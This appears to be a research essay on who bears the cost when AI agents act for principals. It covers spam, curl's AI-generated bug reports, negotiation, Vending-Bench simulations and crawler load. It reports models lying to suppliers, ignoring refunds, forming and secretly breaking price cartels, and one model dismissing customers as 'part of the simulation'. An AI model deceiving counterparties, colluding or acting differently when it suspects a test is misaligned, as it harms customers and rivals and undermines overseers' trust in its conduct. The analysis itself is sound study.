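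Most victims of a sales agent would have a harder time finding out who was responsible and getting the emails stopped. Sage earned nothing from the emails, so it lost no revenue by stopping them. It also publishes its agents' activity, and the email to Pike named the project. A company making $900 per campaign has a reason to continue and no reason to publish its logs. The emails came from "Claude Opus 4.5", and even in this unusually open case, Willison saw people direct their outrage at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

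Another email, sent in 2026 and reproduced in Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), did involve money. Its sender claims to be an autonomous Claude agent with its own server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. A person may have made the story up, but the rules it describes are relevant either way. They forbid the agent to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, evade identity checks or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but they don't limit how many strangers it can email. The operator stood to gain $5.25. If people's time is worth $30 an hour, 63 recipients would together lose the same amount by spending ten seconds each on the message.

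### Bug reports to curl

You can delete a sales email unread and lose almost nothing. But recruiters, journal editors, officials who collect public comments and maintainers of open-source software have to examine a submission to know whether it deserves their attention. Maintainers are the easiest of these groups to study because many work in public and count the submissions they receive.

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. In 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws, and it paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, over 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg blames the drop largely on AI.

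Each report took up three or four of the seven people on the security team for half an hour to three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work, or $45 to $360 at the wage used for the emails, compared with eight cents for a reader of sales mail. Some of the seven had only about three hours a week for curl.

The curl team was already used to bad reports. About 65% of the first 477 described no bug, but the team could usually dismiss those in a few minutes. AI made bad reports look like good ones. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts Stenberg's story of a May 2025 report that included a demonstration of the attack and a record of the crash. The function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the crash record was fake.

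Most of these reports seem to have come from people who asked a chatbot to find a security flaw and passed on the answer. Stenberg says the problem is really the humans. The flood is therefore weak evidence about whether agents overreach when left to themselves, but it does show what happens to a gatekeeper once a plausible submission costs almost nothing to produce. An agent told to earn bounties would have the same incentive as these people and could submit far more. Curl's rewards ran from $500 to $10,000. If a report cost ten cents to generate, sending reports would be profitable as long as more than one in 5,000 won the smallest reward.

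Stenberg tried several ways to shift some of the burden onto senders. He added a form that asked whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also mocked them in public, which helped somewhat. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that one person he ridiculed said it had ruined their professional life. The punishment was therefore uneven, close to nothing for most senders and perhaps severe for one.

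Stenberg abolished the rewards at the end of January 2026. An economist would probably suggest charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report is good. Stenberg had considered charging but decided against it, because handling international payments and disputes would be a burden and some people with genuine findings would stay away.

The junk then disappeared, but ending the rewards may not have been the main reason. In early February, Stenberg thought the change might not make much difference. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, by April, the confirmed share of reports was back at 15 to 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Contributors to more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes his explanation that the AI tools had improved.

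This partly supports the selection argument. A false report wins its sender neither money nor credit, so senders and maintainers both benefit from tools that find real flaws. But maintainers benefit more than senders when fewer reports arrive and each takes less time to read. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that by May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending nearly all his time on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe the reports as "easy to generate" and "hard to process". They rarely include a fix, and an issue can take the team hours or even days.

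Much of this work falls on outsiders, though it isn't an external harm. Fixing a real flaw makes a vast number of devices slightly safer, which may well be worth more than the team's time. But the team does the work, while everyone who uses curl benefits, including companies that pay the project nothing. Duplicate reports are a clearer loss. People running the same tools can report the same flaw several days in a row, and each repeat adds work without making anyone safer.

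Overlong reports also waste the team's time. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. He writes that in a good report, a person first explains the problem briefly and then attaches the rest. Doing this takes the sender a few minutes and saves several other people much more time, so it is a fair example of reasonable diligence.

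Bad code changes take less of the curl team's time, because nobody needs to look at a proposed change until it has passed about 200 automatic tests. Other projects have more trouble. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of proposed changes were low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate rose to almost a third, and burnout was now maintainers' biggest worry about AI. These estimates are impressions rather than counts, and the category includes good AI-generated work as well as bad work. Six in ten contributors said they check AI-generated code line by line before submitting it.

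### What honest senders lose

Junk also harms people who send something worth reading. Suppose one message in six is worth a dollar to its reader and the others are worth nothing. Reading six messages costs fifty cents, so it makes sense to read them all. If only one in twelve is worth a dollar, the reader just breaks even. With any more junk than that, it makes sense to delete everything, including the good messages. The people who sent the extra junk have then deprived honest senders of their audience without bearing any of the loss.

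A letter that discussed your book intelligently used to show that the sender had probably read it, and few people would go to that trouble to cheat you. Sloan, in *ai promotion*, mentions a recent type of AI spam that compliments authors on their work, then invites them to submit it to huge book clubs that don't exist. He argues that AI-written promotional mail raises the "noise floor" and makes it harder for sincere people to write to strangers about their projects. That is one recipient's judgment, and it would be hard to measure how many sincere letters now go unread.

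The losses are easier to see at curl. When the project ended its rewards, good researchers lost them along with bad ones. By an earlier tally, the most successful researcher, Harry Sintonen, had received $29,620 for 25 reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, later announced that the project, overloaded with mostly good reports, would ignore all vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, however they arrived. Someone who found a serious flaw on July 2 had to wait a month to report it, while criminals with the same tools could have found it too.

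Newcomers are losing ways to contribute to open-source software. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes the changes at GitHub. By February 2026, maintainers could refuse code changes from anyone outside the project's list of collaborators. In June, GitHub let them cap how many proposals an outsider could have open at once and stop outsiders from reporting problems in the public issue list. Since October, a project can automatically exempt people from the cap if their account is old enough or if it has accepted enough of their changes before. A first-time contributor with a good fix has no accepted changes, so they would still be capped if their account is also new. Chiang worries most about the limits on reporting problems, because that is how people who can't write code usually take part.

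Chiang also found that 24 of 221 large or important projects ban AI-generated contributions outright, about one in ten, as in the Linux Foundation survey. Such rules can save maintainers time, but he doubts that they make projects much safer. In two attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts that other developers already trusted.

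A bad reputation can also persist after the behavior improves. By October 2026, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI, and Stenberg found them typically accurate. People who remember the earlier flood, or who object to AI in general, still tell him to "ignore the slop", which would leave the reported flaws in curl.

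## Who pays when an agent deceives or squeezes the other side of a deal?

Someone who answers a sales agent's email and negotiates can lose much more than the eight cents they would lose by deleting it, though part of that loss may be a transfer to the principal. How much is transferred depends on whether the agent bargains hard but honestly, deceives the other side, refuses to honor obligations such as refunds, or agrees with rivals to keep prices high.

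### Which losses are transfers

Suppose a wholesaler can supply a case of drinks for $30, and the case is worth $60 to a shop.

| How the deal goes | Wholesaler | Shop | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trade at $50 | +$20 | +$10 | +$30 |
| The shop's agent haggles honestly and gets $40 | +$10 | +$20 | +$30 |
| They trade at $50 after the wholesaler's agent lies about the drinks | +$20 | −$35 | −$15 |

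Haggling makes the shop $10 richer and the wholesaler $10 poorer, but together they gain $30 either way. The wholesaler had no right to the higher price, and a competent, considerate employee would have asked for the discount too. This $10 loss, like business lost to a better offer, does not count as external harm.

In the last row, the wholesaler's agent falsely claims that the drinks are sugar-free, which is what the shop's customers want. The case is therefore worth only $15 to the shop. The shop loses $35, of which $20 goes to the wholesaler. The other $15 benefits no one, because the drinks cost $30 to supply and are worth only $15 to the shop. With an honest agent, the trade would not have happened.

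Other lies change only the price. If the shop's agent invents a rival offer of $40 and the wholesaler matches it, both end up where honest haggling would have put them. The wholesaler has still lost $10 to a lie, which is an external harm, but the whole loss is a transfer. A failed bluff causes real losses. If the agent invents an offer of $28, which the wholesaler won't match, and then refuses to back down, it loses a trade worth $30 to the two sides. Wholesalers who have heard too many invented offers may also start demanding proof of genuine ones, which wastes time.

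Refusing a refund moves money in much the same way. If a $2 bottle gets stuck in a vending machine and the operator refuses a refund, the operator keeps the customer's $2. The time the customer spends complaining is a real loss, and so are the sales that never happen because people have stopped trusting the machine.

Price collusion causes both a transfer and a real loss. Suppose two sellers with vending machines at the same spot buy water for $1 a bottle and, while they compete, sell 100 bottles a week between them at $2. If they agree to charge $3, they sell 70. The remaining buyers pay the sellers an extra $70. The other 30 bottles go unsold. Each was worth perhaps $2.50 to somebody and would have cost $1 to supply, so the real loss is $45. Overall, the sellers gain $40 a week and the buyers lose $85.

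### Lies and refunds in a simulated business

Much of the evidence on how agents treat suppliers, customers and rivals comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation built by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. The agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent works for a fictional company that will judge it solely on its bank balance at the end of the year, which comes close to an instruction to maximize money above all else. In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately. The counterparties are all simulated or other AI agents,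 so nobody has lost real money.

In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three new models, each six times alone and then against one another in four Arena games. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, the company counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose.

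In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. If the second supplier would otherwise have matched the true price, the lie moved 35 cents a can from that supplier to the agent's principal. In another run, Opus lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% each and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list. It wrote in its email that this distributor had just closed, which would have made the claim hard to check.

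GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most customer refunds.

The clearest numbers on refunds come from an earlier set of six Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Refunding customers was therefore cheap for the winner, at about $109 a game. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. It may well have been right, because sales in the simulation depend on factors such as the weather, the season and the price, and Andon Labs does not list the treatment of past customers among them. The agents could also report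 problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply.

The simulation therefore tests agents only when the principal bears almost none of the harm, so it can't show whether the same agents would pay refunds if angry customers stopped buying.

It is also tempting to read the scores as a measure of whether dishonesty pays.

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Reported conduct, alone or in the Arena |
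|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival offers; ignored refund requests; joined cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

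The models that told suppliers the truth are at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. The models also differ in other skills, so comparing them can't show how much lying earns. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but the model may also have been weaker, since it did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which the company lists among its robotics tests. A better experiment would run one model with and without an instruction to deal honestly. Such instructions can work, at least for other kinds of conduct. TechRepublic mentions a test of AI managers in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behavior in every model.

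Agents might also behave differently in a real business. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled reading the paper about the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Fable 5.2 took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed only small orders and came twelfth. Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can tell a simulation from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. The lies in Vending-Bench are therefore good evidence that the models can deceive counterparties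 for money, but weaker evidence of how often they would in a real business.

### When sellers' agents agree on prices

Agents in the Arena can also fix prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied it. When rivals ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. Sending rivals to expensive suppliers was deception, but the markup alone was hard bargaining, since a rival with an empty machine might still have gained from the purchase.

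Later models varied a good deal in how readily they colluded. In five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join and GPT-5.5 always declined. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Part of the gap may be because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but it also proposed coordination more than twice as often per email. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded. A provider can apparently remove or reintroduce this behavior from one model to the next.

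The cartels arose even though the models recognized that price-fixing could be illegal. Opus 5 recognized that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and unethical, but later in the same run thought an agreement could pass as "market stabilization".

Fable 5 nevertheless finished last in its Arena games. A cartel can also benefit a seller that stays out of it, because that seller can charge slightly less and take the cartel's customers. Members have the same incentive to undercut each other. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 once dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. The lower prices presumably benefited the simulated customers, so deceiving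 a fellow cartel member can help the people the cartel was hurting.

Agents may not need to exchange messages to keep prices high. In the water example, each machine earns $70 a week at $3 a bottle. If one cuts its price to $2.90 and takes all the customers, it sells about 73 bottles and earns $139 that week. If the other then competes, both go back to $2 and earn $50 each. The machine that cut its price gains $69 once, then loses $20 every week, so within a month it is worse off. An agent that has learned this pattern has a reason to leave the price alone, even if its principal never mentioned rivals.

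*An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, reviews the research on algorithmic pricing. In simulated markets, Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024) found that independent agents setting prices repeatedly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues used language models as the agents. There is also some evidence from Germany's retail gasoline market, where sellers began using pricing algorithms in 2017, although those algorithms were not language-model agents.

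The reason for this is less clear. One explanation is that algorithms that learn by trial and error try too few alternatives. In simulations of financial trading by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, an algorithm that traded aggressively at an unlucky moment did badly, came to rate aggressive trading as unprofitable and stopped trying it. When every algorithm did this, they all traded cautiously and earned more. If that is the cause, making the algorithms experiment more should bring prices down, and Abada and Lambin (2023) found that it did. The remedy may not work for a language model, because its training text probably included descriptions of price wars.

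Whatever the cause, a principal whose agent does this sees higher profits and may not even know that there is anything to stop.

### How much the weaker side noticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) examined honest bargaining over real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

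Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods only for the deals from one all-Opus run, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between the two models therefore uses deals that nobody carried out, although the agents were bargaining over real belongings and the participants didn't yet know which run counted.

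For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Those gaps are 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. The $27 difference is a pure transfer from the buyer to the seller. Opus users also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. If a weaker agent fails to close a deal that both people would have wanted, that is a real loss, unless somebody else's agent closes a similar one.

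The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

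Nobody had cheated these people, so this isn't a case of external harm. But people who can't tell that they got $38 for a bike that could have fetched $65 will probably also miss a lie that costs them as much. If they did notice, they would switch to a stronger negotiator, which might not be more restrained. Each person in such a market is the principal of one agent and the counterparty of all the others, and may want their own agent to behave in ways they dislike in other people's agents.

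*An Economy of AI Agents* cites other bargaining experiments consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that some agents could get much better deals than others. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that language models bargain roughly as economic theory predicts skilled players would.

Telling an agent to be aggressive had little effect on prices in Project Deal. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either. This is encouraging, but it comes from one company's models in a friendly market among colleagues, some of whom had asked their agents to be nice.

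Hadfield and Koh worry that there could be a race to the bottom as principals become better able to choose their agents' preferences. An old result in bargaining theory is that you gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. It is hard to find a human negotiator with exactly the right attitude, but a principal could in theory give an AI agent almost any attitude.

The case of drinks shows how such a race could work. Two moderate agents split the $30 gain, so each principal gets $15. A tough agent facing a moderate one gets $20 and leaves the other side $10. Two tough agents fail to agree one time in five, so each gets $12 on average. Whatever the other side chooses, a principal does better with a tough agent ($20 rather than $15, or $12 rather than $10). Both principals therefore choose tough agents and average $12 each instead of $15. Together they lose an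 average of $6 of the $30 gain, even though neither agent lies.

### When a cheated counterparty can go elsewhere

The risk that victims will take their business elsewhere deters cheating only if they notice it, know whom to blame and would otherwise have come back.

A regular who buys two bottles of water a week at $2 from a vending machine brings the operator about $104 a year in profit. Refusing that person a $2 refund is a mistake if it creates more than about a 2% chance of losing them. But the operator loses nothing by refusing a tourist who will never pass the machine again. A shop with human staff usually applies one refund policy to everybody, because sorting customers takes effort. An agent with access to payment records could sort them easily and be generous only to people who might return, and its principal would still see excellent customer retention.

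Invented price offers are harder to punish. A supplier can't normally see what a buyer pays elsewhere, so it rarely discovers the lie. Even if it does, it may not gain by leaving. The wholesaler that cut its price to $40 would lose the $10 it still makes on every case if it refused to sell. Its best response is to believe the buyer less next time.

Who bears the harm also depends on whether customers can tell sellers apart. If ten sellers look the same to customers and one of them cheats, customers buy less from all ten. The cheat keeps the whole gain but bears only about a tenth of the lost business.

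Andon Labs noticed a pattern in Fable 5 that would make these gaps worse. The model lied to suppliers and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the company tried to get it to. Andon Labs says it is speculating, but suggests that what the model refused to do depended on how easily someone could detect it rather than how much harm it would do. If so, such an agent would behave worst where customers can't punish it.

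Customers can't escape collusion by switching between the colluding sellers. If one machine charges $3, the other does too. Only a new seller or a member that breaks the agreement can offer a better price.

A more hopeful argument is that buyers will have agents too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that many markets already pit an expert against a novice. A family buys a home perhaps once a decade from people who sell homes every day, and a used-car buyer knows much less about the car than the dealer. An agent could read every document, ask many sellers for quotes at once and draw on millions of earlier deals. *An Economy of AI Agents* adds that easier searching can make sellers compete harder.

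Checking a seller's claims before the deal also protects one-off buyers, whose threat to leave doesn't deter the seller. A shop's agent that checked the ingredients of every case would catch the false sugar-free claim. A seller whose lies never work loses nothing by telling the truth, even if the harm from lying would never come back to the seller.

How well deception works depends on the lie and on the agent being lied to. When GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, played Vending-Bench, it trusted its suppliers too much. It bought soda at $2.40 a can, and once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business. Newer models drive harder bargains, but an agent can't look up the truth when the lie is about something only the other side knows, such as what a buyer pays its current supplier.

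Better protection can also cost more. A simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $104 in API fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A large company can afford the stronger agent for a big contract, but somebody selling an old bike will probably use whatever comes with their phone. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to look for ways to exploit agents' decision rules, much as websites manipulate search rankings. They warn that the market as a whole can turn out badly even if each person is right to use an agent.

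Buyers' agents are least useful against sellers that keep prices high together, and quick price comparison could help those sellers. In the water example, cutting the price to $2.90 earned an extra $69 in profit because the rival took a week to respond. If the rival's agent checks prices every day, the extra profit is only about $10, and the price cut stops being worthwhile within a few days.

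## Who pays when agents use up capacity that others need?

An agent that checks a rival's prices once a day adds almost no load to the rival's website. If a hundred agents check every few seconds, the site may slow down for everyone, even though each agent is doing something lawful that a person could do by hand. The harm comes from their combined traffic, which no single principal controls.

### A hundred agents on one server

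Suppose 100 companies each have an agent that watches prices on the same public website. The server can answer 1,000 requests a minute promptly, and a prompt answer is worth one cent to the company that asked. Each request above 1,000 slows all the answers slightly and reduces the value of each by 0.002 cents. If each agent sends ten requests a minute, the server is exactly at that limit and each company gets ten cents' worth of answers a minute.

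One company then tells its agent to keep its prices as fresh as possible, and the agent goes up to 14 requests a minute. The total rises to 1,004, and each answer is now worth 0.992 cents. The company gets 13.9 cents a minute, a gain of 3.9. Each of the other 99 companies loses 0.08 cents, too little to notice, but together they lose 7.9 cents. The extra requests cost the others about twice what they earn the company. It would hold back only if it had to bear about half of that loss itself.

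The other companies face the same choice.

| What the agents send per minute | Value of one answer | A company sending 10 gets | A company sending 14 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All send 10 | 1.000 cents | 10.0 cents | – |
| One sends 14, the rest 10 | 0.992 cents | 9.9 cents | 13.9 cents |
| One sends 10, the rest 14 | 0.208 cents | 2.1 cents | 2.9 cents |
| All send 14 | 0.200 cents | – | 2.8 cents |

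A company gets more by sending 14, whatever the others do, so all 100 send 14. This puts the server 40% over capacity, and each company ends up with 2.8 cents instead of 10. The site's human visitors have to wait too.

The selection argument doesn't apply here, even though the companies bear this harm. A company that switched to a more restrained agent would drop from 2.8 cents to 2.1, because nearly all of its loss comes from the other 99 companies. Investors in Pinter's model had the same problem with their shared risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that agents that respect a common resource soon lose out to those that don't.

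In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven very small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource. An agent won a round by using the resource when it wasn't overloaded or by holding back when it was. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most successful group won 84% of rounds, while the system was overloaded about 92% of the time. These agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by holding back, so their high win rate doesn't show that greed helped them. The more useful finding is that when capacity was scarce, agents that learned from experience tended to move together and caused more overloads than agents that each decided at random, with the odds set to match the capacity.

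### Load on Wikipedia and smaller sites

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has published some of the most detailed figures. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that the bandwidth for downloading images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs that collect images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, which implies that a bot's page view causes about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centers close to readers, and people mostly read those pages. Crawlers, the programs that work through websites page by page, also request obscure pages, which cost more to serve because they have to come from a central data center.

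Heavy use can also do harm by taking up spare capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 presidential debate, which doubled the Wikimedia Foundation's normal network traffic. Some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The foundation says it would normally have coped with the surge, but bots had already taken up some of its spare capacity.

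Most of this evidence is not specifically about agents that work for users. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build search indexes, fetchers that get a page to answer a user's question, and agents that operate websites. A training crawler works for an AI company, which is both its principal and its provider, while a fetcher works for the person who asked the question. Mueller and colleagues mainly blame training crawlers, but their figures combine all bots.

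Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, sorts crawlers by purpose. Its figures, cited in *terms.txt* (2026), show that training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests it could classify in June 2026. Mixed-purpose crawlers made more than 36% of those requests, leaving less than 12% for everything else. The figures can't show how much of the mixed traffic served a particular user.

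The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes a more recent case that does involve agents. The foundation reports that agents it believes OpenAI operated made millions of automated requests to its public interfaces, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata, its database of facts. It says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. OpenAI seems to have run the agents itself, which would make it their principal.

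The foundation says it is already paying for the increase in bot and agent activity. Most of that money comes from donors. The Daily Dot's *It’s really not fair* reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said AI bots were costing "a lot of money" and that donors weren't giving it to subsidize Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Smaller sites have less spare capacity to absorb the load. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, which publishes water quality data for New York State. Its site was serving about 7,500 pages a day. AI bots and crawlers made up an estimated 80 to 95% of that traffic and slowed the site for people. Weird Gloop, which hosts wikis for video games such as Minecraft, says in a post quoted in OSnews' *“AI” tools shit where they eat* that without constant countermeasures, bots would use about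 ten times as much computing power as everything else combined.

### How many requests one question causes

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, cite a Cloudflare figure that AI services' requests to fetch pages for users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. They put test pages on two of their own websites, asked AI services questions about the pages and read the server logs to see how the fetchers behave.

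For each question, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers typically sent one request, while xAI's sent six. When the server returned a temporary error, Anthropic's fetcher stopped after one request, OpenAI's sent three to eight, and xAI's sent five to seven. None of the services waited when the server's response specified a delay before retrying.

The selection argument does not apply here because the user sees only the answer. Someone choosing between two assistants can compare their speed and accuracy, but not how many requests each sent to other people's servers. If sending six requests at once makes an answer slightly faster or more reliable, users may even prefer the assistant that does it.

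Providers show some restraint when it saves them money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question, which also reduces the load on the website. But answers can then be half an hour to more than a day out of date, and a publisher that charges per fetch gets paid only once for many answers.

Anthropic's fetcher checked robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors may read, but OpenAI's and xAI's did not. OpenAI says the file's rules may not apply because a person starts each request. That argument is reasonable when one person wants to read one page, since an ordinary browser doesn't check the file either. It is weaker when the fetcher keeps sending requests to a server that is already failing.

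### Load on GitHub

GitHub has a different problem, because much of its extra traffic comes from useful work. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) says AI-assisted and agentic development accounts for a "large part" of its rapid traffic growth. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*.

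A single upload can also lead automatic testing and scanning systems to read the code thousands of times, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. GitHub began a tenfold expansion in October 2025, but by February it had decided it needed a thirtyfold one (ITPro, *The GitHub outage explained*).

Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, put the number of commits (saved code changes) at 1 billion for all of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kumari gives 7.38 billion for September 2026 alone, more than five times the number a year earlier. The two totals can't be counts of the same thing, because Kumari's comparison implies more than a billion commits in September 2025 alone.

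On August 17, GitHub had an outage that lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, traffic reached a new peak and a critical component failed to scale with it. Software that kept retrying failed requests added more traffic during the recovery. GitHub blames itself for adding capacity too slowly and does not name agents as the cause. Most of its nine incidents in May had other triggers, such as a database column that ran out of numbers and an automated system that mistakenly suspended one of GitHub's own accounts. Agents are therefore a better explanation for the growth in demand than for any particular outage.

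GitHub pays for the new hardware, but it also earns money from AI coding tools. A developer who loses a day's work in an outage may get no benefit from other people's agents.

### Tables, tickets and free computing time

Agents can also use up capacity by reserving it. Suppose 100 diners want a table on Friday and the town has 100 tables. An agent told to "get us somewhere good" might book four tables and let its principal choose on the night. If every agent does this, the first 25 diners hold all the tables, and the other 75 find nothing until some of those 25 cancel.

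If each late cancellation costs a restaurant an average of $60 in profit, after allowing for tables it refills, the three spare bookings cost restaurants $180. The extra choice is worth perhaps $15 to the diner. If canceling is free, the agent's best choice for its principal is to make all four bookings. A $6 cancellation fee would change that, since three cancellations would cost the diner $18. The returned share would be only 0.1, which is enough because the diner gains so little from the spare bookings.

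An empty table or a missed doctor's appointment is a real loss, because nobody can use it the next day. Ticket resale is closer to a transfer, because somebody still uses the seat. If an agent buys a concert ticket for $50 and its principal resells it for $120, the fan pays $70 more and the principal gets that money. The real losses are the seats that don't resell and the time fans spend looking for tickets. People were using simple programs to grab tickets long before AI agents. There seems to be no public count of the tables, tickets or appointments that agents hold.

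Providers offer free computing time on the assumption that most people won't use much of it. A programmer might run a set of tests once, after finishing a change, while an agent might run them after every small edit. If the agent uses up one account's free allowance, it could open another account. Use of GitHub Actions, a service that runs such tests, rose from 500 million minutes a week in 2023 to 1 billion in 2025, and had reached 2.1 billion partway through a week in early April 2026. Those figures don't separate free from paid use, or agents from people.

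### When the principal pays for what it uses

If a principal pays the full cost of each request, the harm stops being external. GitHub has moved partway there with its AI coding assistant, Copilot, which has consumed credits since June 1, 2026, as GitHub announced. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Stabilitätsprobleme, Engpässe, Ärger*, the new system charges by the token, so light users no longer subsidize heavy ones, whose costs are likely to rise steeply. A developer whose agent tries the same failed fix fifty times now has a reason to stop it.

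The price also has to include the cost to other users. In the server example, the electricity for one more request might cost almost nothing, but when the server is full, that request costs the other companies about two cents. The website could give each company ten free requests a minute and charge one cent for each extra request. An agent that went from ten requests to 14 would then earn its principal at most 3.9 cents more and cost it four cents in charges, so all 100 companies would stay at ten.

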